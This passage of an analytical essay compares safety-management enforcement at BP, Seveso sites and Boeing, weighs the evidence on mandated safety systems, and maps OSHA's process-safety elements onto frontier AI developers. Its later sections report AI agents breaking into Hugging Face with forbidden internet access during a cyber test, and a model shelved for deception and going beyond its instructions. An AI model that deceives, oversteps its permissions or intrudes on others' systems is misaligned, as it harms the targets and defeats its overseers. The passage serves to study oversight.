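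OSHA withdrew the 110 citations because BP produced documents showing that the equipment met accepted practice, was out of service or was not covered by the standard. OSHA had therefore overstated its case. But the standard requires a refinery to keep a file showing that its covered equipment follows good practice, and BP supplied this evidence only after OSHA had cited it. Both facts matter when judging BP's competence from the number of citations.

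BP paid about $85 million in fines over seven years. OSHA's *BP Settlement Agreement Fact Sheet* says BP set aside $500 million for the repairs and improvements. A company that compared only those two numbers would have paid the fines instead of fixing the refinery. More fines could have followed, and another explosion would have cost far more, but managers can easily persuade themselves that an explosion won't happen.

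Besides paying money, BP had to agree in the 2010 settlement to analyse the pressure relief and other protective layers in all 28 of the refinery's process units on a fixed schedule, send OSHA quarterly reports and let outside experts audit its progress. OSHA also gained a line of communication to BP's board. If an analysis revealed a risk of catastrophic release, BP had to protect its workers at once, by shutting the process down if necessary. The settlement thus gave OSHA something close to the power to stop operations, which it lacks by law.

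In July 2012, OSHA confirmed that BP had corrected all the failures covered by the 2010 agreement. BP may have done so because of the larger fine, the closer supervision, or a wish to avoid more trouble after its 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. The case shows that a record fine and a signed promise were not enough the first time. It is also a poor example of enforcement before an accident, because OSHA's leverage over the refinery came from the settlement that followed the explosion.

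### Closing a Seveso site

European authorities have less choice, because Article 19 of the Seveso III Directive obliges them to close a site whose precautions are seriously deficient. The wording goes back to the previous directive, whose text Papadakis and Porter reproduce. That directive allowed a country to close one installation, or part of one, instead of a whole chemical works. Countries could also stop an operator that had missed the deadline for a required report.

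The European Commission counted 67 sites that authorities closed under this duty from 2019 to 2022, or about 17 a year. They were in nine of the 27 member states and made up 0.6 percent of all Seveso sites.

The meaning of "seriously deficient" is less clear. The Commission gives only one example, a serious failure to take the actions that an earlier inspection had required. By that standard, BP's refinery in 2009 would have been a strong candidate for at least partial closure, since it had left important safety work undone for four years. Inspectors can also confirm a missed deadline from the record, which is easier than judging whether a hazard study is weak.

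The Commission describes none of the 67 cases. A large refinery closed over its relief valves and a fireworks store closed over a missing fire wall would each count as one case. Without the reasons for the closures, their length and the size of the sites, other operators can't learn what would get their own sites closed, and outsiders can't tell whether authorities in different countries apply the same test.

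### The cap on Boeing's production

The FAA can fine a manufacturer, and it can suspend or revoke the certificate that the manufacturer needs to build aircraft. For years it relied on fines and settlements with Boeing. The FAA's *Boeing Settlement Agreement* (2021) reduced the penalties in two cases by a total of $1 million because Boeing had improved one of its quality processes. This rewards a firm for fixing the fault, although $1 million is a very small sum for a company of Boeing's size.

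After the door plug came off the Alaska Airlines flight in January 2024, the FAA grounded 171 aircraft of the same type within hours. On January 24, the FAA (2024) refused to let Boeing raise 737 MAX production above 38 a month until the company had fixed its quality control problems to the agency's satisfaction. Shepardson and Catchpole called the cap unprecedented. They explained that it hurt Boeing because a planemaker receives most of the price when it delivers the aircraft, and Boeing was deep in debt.

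The condition was vague at first, but the FAA gradually made it more definite. In February it gave Boeing 90 days to write a plan to address the findings of a special audit and of the expert panel on Boeing's safety culture. The plan had to include steps to develop the safety management system and integrate it with the quality system, according to the FAA's *Updates on Boeing 737-9 MAX Aircraft* (2024). Boeing delivered the plan in May. In *Press Conference on Boeing’s Roadmap for Continuous Improvement*, FAA head Whitaker said that the plan was only a beginning and that Boeing now had to carry it out.

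Senior FAA officials then met Boeing every week to review its figures. AirInsight reported that the two sides had agreed on six quality indicators, which they checked monthly and which governed any increase in production. In July 2025 the FAA's next head, Bryan Bedford, said the agency would also evaluate Boeing's supply chain before deciding on an increase, according to Profit's *US aviation regulators to assess Boeing’s supply chain before lifting 737 MAX* (2025).

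The FAA relaxed the limit in steps. In October 2025 it allowed 42 aircraft a month, after what Yamat and Funk (2025) described as extensive reviews of the production lines. In May 2026 Boeing passed a final review for 47, after testing its system at that rate, according to AviationPros. Boeing hopes to reach 52 in 2027. Airways' *Wing Output Slows Boeing's Bid to Stabilize 737 MAX* reported that by September 2026 the obstacle was Boeing's own wing output.

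Small steps were a sensible way to test the factory. Workers who make few mistakes at 38 aircraft a month may make many more at 47, when they have less time to wait for a missing part or redo a bad rivet. But the indicators measured production quality, so good results are solid evidence that the factory was making fewer errors and weaker evidence that Boeing would notice an unfamiliar hazard. Boeing said that its safety management system had guided the increase to 42 a month, but any company in its position would say the same.

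A remark by Boeing's chief executive, Kelly Ortberg, is more persuasive. In May 2026 he said that the Renton factory could not reach 57 aircraft a month, a rate the company had once hoped for there, "with our current safety and quality processes". Boeing is opening another line in Everett instead. If a safety process made Boeing give up a production target, it probably has some effect on how the company operates.

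### Is closure too severe to use?

A regulator that closes a big plant puts people out of work, disrupts customers and risks a lawsuit. If its inspectors have misjudged the danger, it will have done all this for nothing. Managers know this, so they may treat the threat of closure as a bluff. The argument seems strongest for a firm like Boeing, which had more than 6,200 commercial aircraft on order in April 2026. Revoking its production certificate would have harmed airlines and suppliers as well as the company.

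The usual reply is that regulators need smaller sanctions that they are willing to use. Suppose, with invented figures, that correcting a weak system would cost a firm $2 million and a closure would cost it $50 million. If managers put the chance of closure at one in 100, its expected cost is only $500,000, so they will wait. If they see a one in three chance of a production limit that would cost $10 million, the expected cost is about $3.3 million, so they will pay for the correction. The milder sanction works better because managers think the regulator is more likely to impose it. Once the regulator has used it, they may also take the threat of closure more seriously.

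The Seveso figures count against the strongest version of the argument, since authorities in nine countries did close sites. They don't refute a narrower version, that regulators close small firms and spare large ones, because the Commission doesn't report sizes. Boeing's case supports the reply better. Small fines had not fixed its production and revocation was hardly thinkable, but the FAA was able to cap production for 21 months and then loosen the cap as the evidence improved. However, it imposed the cap only after an accident, even though it already had much of the evidence about Boeing's removal procedure.

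Graduated sanctions also take time. At Texas City, OSHA took four years to move from a fine and a settlement to a far larger fine, and the refinery kept running in the meantime. A regulator that finds a danger of catastrophe has to be able to skip the early steps, as the FAA did when it grounded the 171 aircraft.

### Reading a low closure rate

A closure rate of 0.6 percent in four years has several possible explanations. Very few sites may be seriously deficient, authorities may avoid confrontation, or inspectors may miss the worst faults. The threat of closure may also have its greatest effect at sites that never receive an order, because their operators correct faults first.

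The 18 countries that reported no closures are also hard to judge because a country with few sites could easily have none by chance. At the average rate, a country with 50 sites would have a 74 percent chance of closing none in four years. A country with 1,000 sites would average about six closures over the same period, so a report of none would need explaining.

An outsider can learn almost nothing about a single site's safety management from the fact that it is open. If 10 percent of Seveso sites had seriously weak systems and all 67 closures were at weak sites, about 9.5 percent of the sites still open would be weak. Authorities could make the number of closures far more useful by also publishing how many operators they formally threatened with closure and how many of those corrected the fault in time.

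## Whether mandated systems reduce major accidents

When OSHA justified the cost of its Process Safety Management standard (PSM), it predicted that in the sixth to tenth years the standard would reduce the risk by 80 percent and prevent 264 deaths and 1,534 injuries and illnesses a year (quoted in Rosenthal et al.). A reduction that large would have strongly supported the theory that bad management causes most major accidents. The evidence researchers have gathered since is much weaker, though it doesn't show that the mandates fail.

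### Accidents after the rules took effect

The early figures were discouraging. Elliott, a co-author of Rosenthal's, found no significant trend in accidents or injuries in the first five years of reports (1995 to 1999) under the EPA's Risk Management Program. In Europe, Pitblado concluded in 2004 that the major accidents reported under the Seveso directives had not clearly become rarer or less severe over the previous 10 to 20 years. But the American reports are a poor test of OSHA's prediction. They begin about three years after PSM, so they would miss an early improvement, and they end just as the predicted 80 percent reduction was due.

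A longer run of American data looks more favourable to mandates. EPA's *Accident Epidemiology and the RMP Rule* summarizes research by the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School on about 10,000 sites that the programme had covered continuously since it began. Over roughly a decade, these sites reported accidents less and less often, even though economic activity and the hazard level at covered sites were rising.

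But all those sites were under the rule, so nobody knows how their accidents would have changed without it. The group also leaves out sites that closed or got rid of their dangerous chemicals, and those sites may have been less safe than the rest. Fewer accidents also doesn't necessarily mean less harm, because a handful of disasters such as Texas City largely determined the average severity.

A firm's finances may also affect its accident rate. *Drivers of accident preparedness and safety*, which reviews research on some 15,000 American sites from 1994 to 2000, reports more accidents at sites whose parent companies had more debt relative to equity, and fewer where the parent had higher sales. If the chemical industry has a few profitable years after a rule takes effect, a simple before-and-after comparison could make the rule appear responsible for an improvement that came from better finances.

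Small counts of major accidents can easily mislead, as British figures reproduced by Rosenthal and colleagues show. Sites covered by Britain's version of Seveso II had ten major accidents in 1999–2000, then four, four, two and one in the following years, a fall of 90 percent. Over the same period, lesser failures at these sites, such as burst pressure vessels and escapes of flammable substances, fell only 14 percent, from 177 a year to 152. If the sites had really become ten times safer, lesser failures should probably have fallen much further.

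### Comparing firms with better and worse systems

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by comparing firms with one another in the same period. Thomas searched for such studies in a review for the Australian Transport Safety Bureau and kept 37 of 2,009 papers. Twenty-three of them concerned ordinary workplace injuries, and 18 relied only on what people said about safety in their own organizations. A manager who is proud of the firm's safety management system may also overrate its safety, so a link between the two answers is weak evidence that the system improves safety.

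Only one study in the review was a randomized trial, and it measured whether the firms' safety programmes improved, not whether anyone was safer. Only four studies used objective data on rare, severe accidents, and Thomas describes three of them in the discussion.

Hurst and colleagues (1996) tested an audit tool at six major-hazard sites in four European countries. The audit scores did not predict lost-time injuries or releases of dangerous substances, although Thomas notes that they predicted, to some extent, accidents that workers reported themselves. The study is weak evidence against audits because six sites were far too few. Rosenthal and colleagues calculate that an average British major-hazard site reported a dangerous release or similar failure about once in ten years, and at that rate six sites would together have fewer than one a year.

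Such a test is much easier with ordinary injuries. Carder and Ragan surveyed employees at 12 sites of one company about management's commitment, training, supervision and their own involvement. Sites with better scores tended to have lower injury rates over three years, with a correlation of −0.87.

Mearns and colleagues (2003) studied British offshore installations run by 13 oil and gas companies. Thomas's summary links management commitment and health promotion to lower accident rates, but the fuller results in Rosenthal and colleagues are mixed. In the first year, fewer workers reported having had an accident on installations that scored well on those two practices. In the second year, no management practice predicted how many workers reported accidents, and installations with better scores for management commitment had more official reports of dangerous occurrences, perhaps because committed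 managers report more of them. Higher overall scores were associated with fewer lost-time injuries, so the study supports good management in general, but it doesn't identify which practices prevent disasters.

### Injury rates and chemical accidents

In "Linking OII and RMP*Info Data", Elliott, Kleindorfer and colleagues (2007) examined whether chemical sites that were good at preventing everyday injuries also had fewer major accidents. They matched the injury records of 1,086 American sites with their accident reports for 1996 to 2000.

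In an initial comparison, sites that had reported an accident involving a death, an evacuation, environmental damage or at least $100,000 in property damage had injury rates 24 percent lower than other sites. This is probably because poultry plants have many injuries but hold relatively small quantities of dangerous chemicals, while petrochemical plants have fewer injuries but hold far more explosive material.

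The researchers therefore gave each site a hazard score. A chemical held at its reporting threshold added nothing, and each doubling of the quantity above that added one point. After they adjusted for this score, injury rates were not statistically significantly related to either chemical accidents that injured people or more damaging chemical accidents. Sites with more than ten injuries per 100 workers a year seemed to have more chemical accidents that hurt someone, but a pattern at least that strong would arise by chance about 14 percent of the time.

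Thomas's summary, that the study established "no real relationship", is fair, but only 53 sites had the more damaging kind of accident, so the study could easily have missed a modest relationship. It also compared two kinds of outcome and didn't examine the sites' management systems, so it can't show whether those systems work. Thomas's review therefore has even less evidence on major accidents than its count of four suggests.

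The study still does not support relying on low injury rates. An independent panel concluded that BP had done so before the Texas City explosion.

According to the discussion in Thomas's review, even the latest research can't adequately answer whether safety management systems reduce accidents. That is a better guide to the evidence than the review's opening message that the systems do "appear to reduce accidents and improve safety in high-risk industries".

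Thomas also gives a reason to support these systems without trials. Nobody has run a randomized trial of parachutes, and a firm obviously has to find the cause of an accident to stop it from recurring. This is a good argument for investigating accidents, but it is less convincing for a whole system of a dozen or more elements, because it isn't obvious that each one works. Thomas adds that as the list of elements grows, firms may spend less time and effort on the ones that matter most.

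### Evidence from injuries and pollution

Studies of ordinary injuries and pollution can at least show whether a legal mandate changes what firms do. Robson, Clarke and colleagues (2005), in *The Effectiveness of Occupational Health and Safety Management Systems*, started with 4,807 studies and found only nine of acceptable quality. Five of the nine concerned legally required systems, three in Norway and two in Canada.

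The most useful of the five studies compared injury claims at 637 workplaces in Ontario before and after a 1979 law that required many employers to set up joint safety committees. Lost-time injuries in manufacturing were about 18 percent lower after the law. They did not change significantly in retail, where important parts of the law didn't apply. The comparison with retail makes this much better evidence than a simple before-and-after count. But the law included only some parts of a modern safety management system, and it also gave workers the right to refuse dangerous jobs, which may explain some of the reduction.

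Norway required every employer to have a safety management system from 1992. By 1996, 45 percent of firms surveyed said they had fully implemented one, up from 8 percent in 1993. A mandate can therefore have little effect on accidents for years because many firms haven't complied. One Norwegian study found that firms further along with their systems did not have significantly better accident trends, but its accident data stopped about six months after the rule took effect.

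The four acceptable studies of voluntary systems all reported good results, which made Robson and colleagues suspicious. Three each covered a single workplace and seemed to have been written by people who had championed the system there. Research on quality management systems, by contrast, had reported failure rates of 67 to 93 percent.

One of the four, at an Australian regional airline, comes closest to testing an aviation system. For eight months, one site had a safety manager, staff discussions of hazards, regular meetings with management and a confidential reporting system, while another had only the reporting system. Staff at the first site filed 48 hazard reports, and the airline acted on 13 hazards. Staff at the second, which was only slightly smaller, filed nine reports, which apparently led to no action. Reporting seems to work better when people can see that someone is listening,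 but the trial was far too small and short to measure any effect on accidents.

Robson and colleagues concluded that there was too little evidence to recommend for or against safety management systems, whether voluntary or mandatory.

The evidence that mandates reduce pollution is stronger. Bennear (2007), in *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?*, used data on about 31,000 American manufacturing plants to study laws in 14 states that required firms to plan how to reduce pollution. Plants under these laws cut their toxic releases more than other plants did, so planning mandates evidently can change how firms behave. But because a plant releases some pollution every year, its managers can see whether a new process releases less, and they get no such feedback on whether it has made an explosion less likely.

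### Responsible Care and outside certification

The American Chemistry Council has required its members to join its own safety and environmental programme, Responsible Care, since 1988. For years the programme had little outside checking. In 1992 a public interest group telephoned 192 member sites and asked nine questions about policies that they had agreed to make public. Only 58 percent responded, and 17 percent of those answered every question. From 2005 the council required independent auditors to certify its members' management systems.

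Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014), in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, followed 1,460 chemical sites from 1995 to 2010 to test whether certification reduced accidents. They compared the change at member sites after 2005 with the change at other sites and found no significant effect on accidents overall, deaths, or accidents related to the programme's own safety codes.

The result is weaker than the large sample suggests, because the sites had only 150 accidents in the whole period. At their average rate, the member sites would have had about 20 accidents in the six years after certification began, so the study could have missed a worthwhile improvement. Because the other sites were also subject to OSHA's rules, the study measures what certification added to existing regulation and can't show what would happen without that regulation.

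Earlier research covering 1988 to 2001 had found that members of Responsible Care had significantly fewer accidents. The estimated reduction was about three accidents per 100 plants a year with one statistical method and about 0.7 with another. Li and colleagues studied a later period and found no significant benefit from membership. They suggest that the programme may have helped mainly in its early years, or that the rest of the industry had caught up.

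### The European Commission's accident counts

The European Commission is far more confident about its own regime. In its 2025 report, it calls the accident figures for 2019 to 2022 "evidence that the Seveso III Directive significantly contributes" to keeping major accidents rare.

The figures show that major accidents are rare, but not why. The Commission has no comparison group of similar sites outside the directive. Operators also have their own reasons to prevent accidents, including insurance costs, lawsuits and the price of a new plant. These would surely prevent some accidents even without the directive, and the Commission doesn't try to estimate how many.

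The Commission seems to have counted every entry in the EU's accident database for the four years as a major accident. Its report concludes that major accidents fell to 22 a year, from an average of just under 30 over the longer period since 2005. The database had 87 entries for the four years, or 21.75 a year, but only 62 were major accidents, while 24 were near misses and one was an "other" event. The correct average is 15.5 a year, which would make the Commission's case look better.

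But that average is probably too low. The database listed 16 major accidents in 2019, 16 in 2020, 24 in 2021 and only six in 2022. The Commission leaves out accidents still under investigation and says reports typically appear six months to two years after an accident, so the 2022 figure may well rise. Britain, which had about 8 percent of Seveso sites in 2018, also left the EU during the period.

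The casualty figures are no more reliable. The report's text gives 40 deaths over the four years, but the yearly deaths in its chart add up to 24.

### How much data a fair test would need

The 11,059 sites over four years amount to about 44,000 site-years. If the count of 62 major accidents is accurate, the rate is 1.4 per 1,000 site-years, or one per site in roughly 700 years.

In a hypothetical experiment, a researcher exempts half of Europe's Seveso sites from the directive at random and compares accident rates in the two halves. Such tests are usually designed to have a 5 percent chance of finding a difference when there is none and an 80 percent chance of detecting a real one. Each group would then need about 7.85 × (*a* + *b*) ÷ (*a* − *b*)² site-years, where *a* is the accident rate without the directive and *b* is the rate with it. The factor 7.85 comes from the 5 and 80 percent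 figures. The table uses the current European rate for *a*.

| Reduction in major accidents | Site-years needed in each group | Length of the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| 80 percent | About 10,500 | 2 years |
| 50 percent | About 34,000 | 6 years |
| 30 percent | About 106,000 | 19 years |
| 10 percent | About 1.06 million | 192 years |

A 30 percent reduction in major accidents would be a great achievement for any safety law, but confirming it would take 19 years even in an experiment that no government would allow. The 80 percent reduction OSHA predicted would be easy to detect with a comparison group. The disappointing trends in the early data are therefore much stronger evidence against an 80 percent reduction than against a moderate one.

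Researchers can get results sooner by counting less serious accidents. The EPA's definition of a reportable accident is broader than the European one, and each of its sites averages one every 40 years. At that rate, detecting a 30 percent reduction would take only about 5,800 site-years per group, and the EPA's 15,430 sites would provide enough for both groups in less than a year.

In America, the main obstacle to measuring the mandate's effect on accidents is the lack of a comparison group. Researchers could compare sites holding slightly more than the threshold quantity of a chemical with sites holding slightly less. The two groups should be fairly similar, apart from whether the rule applies to them. But sites below the threshold don't have to report their accidents to the programme, so a regulator would first have to collect that information.

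### A clean record at one firm

Judging a single site from these numbers is much harder. At the European rate, an average site has a 97 percent chance of going 20 years without a major accident, and a site ten times as dangerous still has a 76 percent chance. A site would need about 2,100 years without a major accident to show with 95 percent confidence that it was no more dangerous than average.

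A major accident is much stronger evidence that a site is dangerous than a clean record is that it is safe. Suppose that 10 of every 100 sites are ten times as dangerous as the rest, and that the rest have the average European rate of major accidents. Without other information, an outsider should put the chance that a site is one of the dangerous ones at 10 percent. After 20 years without a major accident, that chance falls only to about 8 percent. If the site has had at least one major accident in that time, the chance rises to about 50 percent.

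Amendola, whom Rosenthal and colleagues quote, reached a similar conclusion from accident investigations. When a site had its first major accident, investigators usually found faults in its management system, such as unidentified hazards, poor training or a failure to learn from near misses. Some of those faults had presumably existed for years without causing a major accident.

A large company's record is more informative because it covers more sites. A company that ran 30 average sites for 20 years would have a 43 percent chance of avoiding a major accident. A company whose sites were twice as dangerous would have a 19 percent chance, and one whose sites were ten times as dangerous would have almost none. A clean record over that many sites and years makes it very unlikely that the company is terrible, but it could still be worse than average.

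Any record also describes the past, so it may not reflect recent changes in a company. DuPont had a strong reputation for safety when it restructured in the mid-1980s to become more competitive. Its managers assumed that safety would hold up without their attention for a while. In one of its most safety-conscious departments, injuries that kept people off work rose from one or two a year to ten in the first half of 1987. If DuPont's control of major hazards had weakened similarly, the company might have gone many years without an accident that revealed it.

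## The fourteen elements applied to frontier AI development

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains general-purpose AI models at or near the limit of current capability. These companies have a short accident history, and each new model may do things that earlier ones couldn't, so a clean record is even weaker evidence of safety for them than for a refinery. An outsider therefore has to look at how the company manages its hazards, and OSHA's fourteen elements can serve as a checklist.

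Many developers already publish a frontier AI framework, a document describing how they assess and manage catastrophic risk from their models. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, compared twelve companies' frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), Campos, Papadatos and colleagues proposed how developers should manage these risks, borrowing from aviation, nuclear power and other industries.

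The table pairs each OSHA element with its nearest counterpart at an AI developer. An asterisk marks a practice that Campos and colleagues recommend under their own headings. The pairings, the requests an inspector could make and the ratings are the author's interpretation. "Close" means the element would need little rewriting, "partial" means an important part of it has no counterpart, and "poor" means most of it has none. A "close" rating doesn't mean developers carry out the practice well.

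Most of the examples come from OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* and *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI's account of a break-in by its own AI agents. These examples show what one company says it does, and its rivals may do less.

| Element | Nearest counterpart | What an inspector could ask to see | What developers already do | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (c) Employee participation | Staff contribute to risk assessments and report concerns* | Concerns about the latest model, and the replies | OpenAI accepts incident reports from employees | Close |
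| (d) Process safety information | A file on each model's training, abilities, tools, permissions and safeguards | The file for a model in use today | OpenAI writes a safety report on each covered model | Partial |
| (e) Process hazard analysis | Risk modelling* | The scenarios, the estimates and who disagreed | Nine of twelve companies set capability thresholds, according to METR | Partial |
| (f) Operating procedures | Instructions for running, pausing and restarting training and tests | The rule on who may stop a run | OpenAI expects staff to pause a run if they can't dismiss a severe alert within 30 minutes | Partial |
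| (g) Training | Practice in security and in handling alerts | An engineer on call who can explain what to do | OpenAI regularly trains employees and contractors in security | Close |
| (h) Contractors | Checks on data suppliers, cloud hosts and outside testers | A list of outsiders who can reach the model | OpenAI screens contractors | Partial |
| (i) Pre-startup safety review | A decision before release or internal use* | The evidence, the signature and any objections | Nine of twelve companies set conditions for halting a release, according to METR | Close |
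| (j) Mechanical integrity | Regular tests of monitors, filters and isolation* | Test results since release, and the repairs | OpenAI tests its security by attacking it | Poor |
| (k) Hot work permit | Permission to test a model with safeguards off | The permit for the last such test | OpenAI requires monitoring of tests in which its stronger models use tools | Partial |
| (l) Management of change | New evaluations after changes to a model or its tools* | A log of changes, with the review of each | OpenAI updates some safety reports after material changes | Close |
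| (m) Incident investigation | Investigation of AI incidents and near misses | Dates, causes and finished fixes | OpenAI has a response plan and looks for root causes | Close |
| (n) Emergency planning | Plans to stop models, cut off access and warn victims | A timed drill | OpenAI is clarifying which teams must respond | Partial |
| (o) Compliance audits | Internal and outside audits* | The two latest reports and what changed | OpenAI assesses its framework at least once a year | Close |
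| (p) Trade secrets | Confidential details for the people assessing risk | What assessors asked for and didn't get | OpenAI may consult outside evaluators | Close |

METR's counts also show which elements many of the published frameworks lack. All twelve companies described safeguards for released models, some form of accountability and a way of updating the framework. Only eight set conditions for halting a model's development, and only seven committed to tests designed to bring out a model's full capabilities. A developer whose tests miss capabilities may conclude that it needs no further safeguards. But METR compared documents, so its counts resemble the short American pipeline inspection, which checks whether a plan has the right parts.

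### Changes after the evaluation

PSM requires a review before any change except a like-for-like replacement. An AI developer changes a model by training it on new data or by fine-tuning it, which means training a finished model further for a narrower purpose. The developer can also change what a model can do, without further training, by giving it a web browser, a password or permission to spend money.

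Campos and colleagues warn that "post-training enhancements", such as tools and better prompts, can make a model much more capable without further training. They want developers to repeat evaluations whenever the computing power used in training has grown by a set amount, and also at fixed intervals. The fixed intervals would cover improvements from new tools, which a schedule based only on training would miss.

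OpenAI's framework covers some of these changes. For models under EU law, OpenAI promises to update its safety report if it has reason to believe that something has materially undermined its case for accepting the risks. Its examples include further training that materially changes what a model can do, and new uses or integrations that materially increase risk. It also decides every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating.

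The word "materially" weakens this promise. A refinery has to review a change to find out whether it matters, while OpenAI's wording lets someone decide that a change doesn't matter and skip the full assessment. Developers do need some filter, because ten optional tools allow 1,024 combinations, too many to evaluate. A better filter would list in advance the additions that always need a review, such as internet access or the ability to run code.

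An inspector of AI developers would have one advantage over OSHA's inspectors, because software systems often keep dated records of changes. The inspector could list every permission a model had gained since its evaluation and ask for the review that preceded each one.

OpenAI did respond quickly to one change in August 2026. Its tests of Astra, a model it had not yet released, couldn't rule out "critical" cyber capabilities, the higher of two danger levels in its own rules. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company paused internal activities that fell short of stricter security requirements. It also began requiring monitoring whenever Astra used tools, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). This is what management of change should achieve, but here the warning came from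 testing a new model. A model that passed its tests months ago and has since gained new permissions is easier to overlook.

### Risk modelling as a hazard analysis

A model can't be divided into sections for hazard analysis as a chemical plant can, so Campos and colleagues recommend working from possible harms. Under their approach, developers collect known risks from published research and look for unknown ones through open-ended red teaming, in which testers probe a model without a fixed list of dangers. For the most severe and probable risks, developers write out the steps that lead from the model's abilities to the harm and estimate the probability of each. One step might be a criminal group using the model to find a software flaw.

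The estimates connect three quantities. The risk tolerance is the level of risk the developer commits not to exceed. A key risk indicator measures the danger, usually by what the model can do, and a key control indicator measures how well the safeguards work. Campos and colleagues give a fictional example using Cybench, a set of hacking tasks. Once a model solves 60 percent of them, the developer must reach a certain level of cybersecurity to keep the chance of $500 million in economic damage below 1 percent a year. If it can't, it must pause development.

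Any two of these quantities determine the third. As an invented example, suppose that a model without safeguards would create a 20 percent chance of such damage each year, and that safeguards reduce this chance in proportion to the share of attacks they stop. The safeguards must then stop 95 percent of attacks to bring the risk down to 1 percent. If a more capable model raises the unprotected risk to 40 percent, they must stop 97.5 percent, halving the share of attacks that may get through. Campos and colleagues point out that developers have few safeguards against the worst risks, so in practice developers would often have to limit the model's capabilities instead.

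This requires more of an AI developer than PSM requires of a refinery, because PSM sets no maximum level of risk. Campos and colleagues think regulators should set the risk tolerance, as the FAA does for aircraft designs, which must have less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. When they wrote in early 2025, no AI developer had explicitly set such a tolerance for itself.

The method depends on probabilities that nobody can measure well. Experts would supply many of them, and Campos and colleagues admit that linking a model's abilities to real-world harm remains difficult. A figure of 1 percent can look like a measurement when it is closer to a guess. A written guess is still useful because an inspector can ask where it came from, as with an airline's estimate of how often its pilots fail to correct a drift. A good first document to request would be the risk register that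 Campos and colleagues also recommend, which lists the responsible person, the indicators and the planned actions for each risk.

OpenAI does part of this. It estimates the probability and severity of harm from cyberattacks, from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and from loss of control over a model. But it describes its risk tiers in words and uses "holistic judgment" to decide whether a model has reached one. It also says its tiers for loss of control are mostly exploratory.

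The most useful part for an inspector is OpenAI's promise to document why it accepts a model's remaining risks and the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning may no longer hold. If the reasoning depends on the model having no internet access, for example, the inspector can check whether that has changed.

### The decision to release, and the decision before it

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said this was because the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond its instructions without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). People had expected it to be much better than its predecessor at handling tasks without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1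 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). Deception and overreach are hardest to catch in such tasks.

The decision is good evidence that safety tests can stop a product launch at OpenAI. Without such decisions, a review is hard to distinguish from a formality. But this is only one decision, and OpenAI made it about two months after admitting that its agents had broken into another company's systems, when a bad release would have been especially embarrassing. An inspector would want to know how earlier models had done on the same tests.

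The inspector should also ask who can overrule the reviewers. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, company leadership approves or rejects its recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees these decisions. The inspector would probably learn more from the rejected recommendations than from the approved ones.

METR tried something similar in 2025 when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 before release. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes an "assurance checklist" whose answers made METR more confident that the test results weren't misleading. A regulator could use such a checklist, but it would need to check the company's answers against the company's records.

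Reviewing an AI model only at release is too late. A chemical plant becomes dangerous when the chemicals go in, but a model can do damage while its developer is still training or testing it. OpenAI never intended to release the model mainly responsible for the July break-in. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra also kept it from customers, but that decision alone doesn't show what happened to the model inside the company.

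OpenAI came closest to a pre-startup review after the break-in. In August, it explained that it had paused research in which its frontier models could run code or use tools with internet access, and had examined each workload separately before allowing it to resume. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful results. OpenAI acknowledges that developing these documents into full safety cases is still an aspiration.

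By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described separate safeguards for research, internal deployment and external deployment. An inspector could treat the start of each stage like the startup of an industrial process and ask for the safety review that preceded it.

### Three investigators and six days

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. According to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, OpenAI investigated the incident itself and hired outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate its key findings. It also gave three independent researchers access to the investigation, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI research organizations.

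METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that the three investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit, but invited them back to clear up questions about the data, and then again to give them a more complete set.

They received more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had posted, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' raw reasoning. This was far too much for three people to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

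OpenAI also limited the inquiry. It set the period as June 26 to July 13, which excluded earlier incidents in training and a later intrusion into OpenAI's own infrastructure. The researchers did not examine how OpenAI had conducted its investigation or what it planned to fix. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. The researchers could state whether the cuts mattered, and they reported no important cuts beyond those they had noted. METR acknowledged that some of its drafting choices were influenced by not wanting to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, but it stood by its conclusions.

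PSM, the American chemical safety rule, would have let OpenAI's own staff do the whole investigation, so the outside inquiry was more independent than the rule requires. But it was also narrower, because a PSM investigation must cover the causes of an incident and recommend corrections, whereas METR and Redwood were there mainly to explain the agents' behaviour. An outsider judging OpenAI's competence would be at least as interested in what its managers did.

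OpenAI is the main source for this account of its own serious failure. One of its teams noticed warning signs in late May, including forbidden internet access. OpenAI opened a security incident on July 5 after an outage, but the leaders handling it didn't grasp the significance of those signs, and testing resumed. The broader investigation began only on July 19. PSM requires a firm to begin investigating a near miss within 48 hours, but this deadline doesn't help if the people who see the warning signs don't talk to those who can act on them.

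OpenAI then stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and in late August its largest planned run was still on hold. It also began to tighten its rules on when staff must escalate a concern and who can stop a run or approve a restart. An inspector could test the new rules by asking for the last few severe alerts and checking how long each run continued afterwards.

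OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also announced the return of outsiders in November, with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce to evaluate the company's models and safeguards. The arrangements include a secure on-site workspace and protocols for settling disputes, talking to employees and publishing results. These assessors might catch a problem before it causes an accident, whereas the August inquiry came too late to do so.

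### A model that gains new tools

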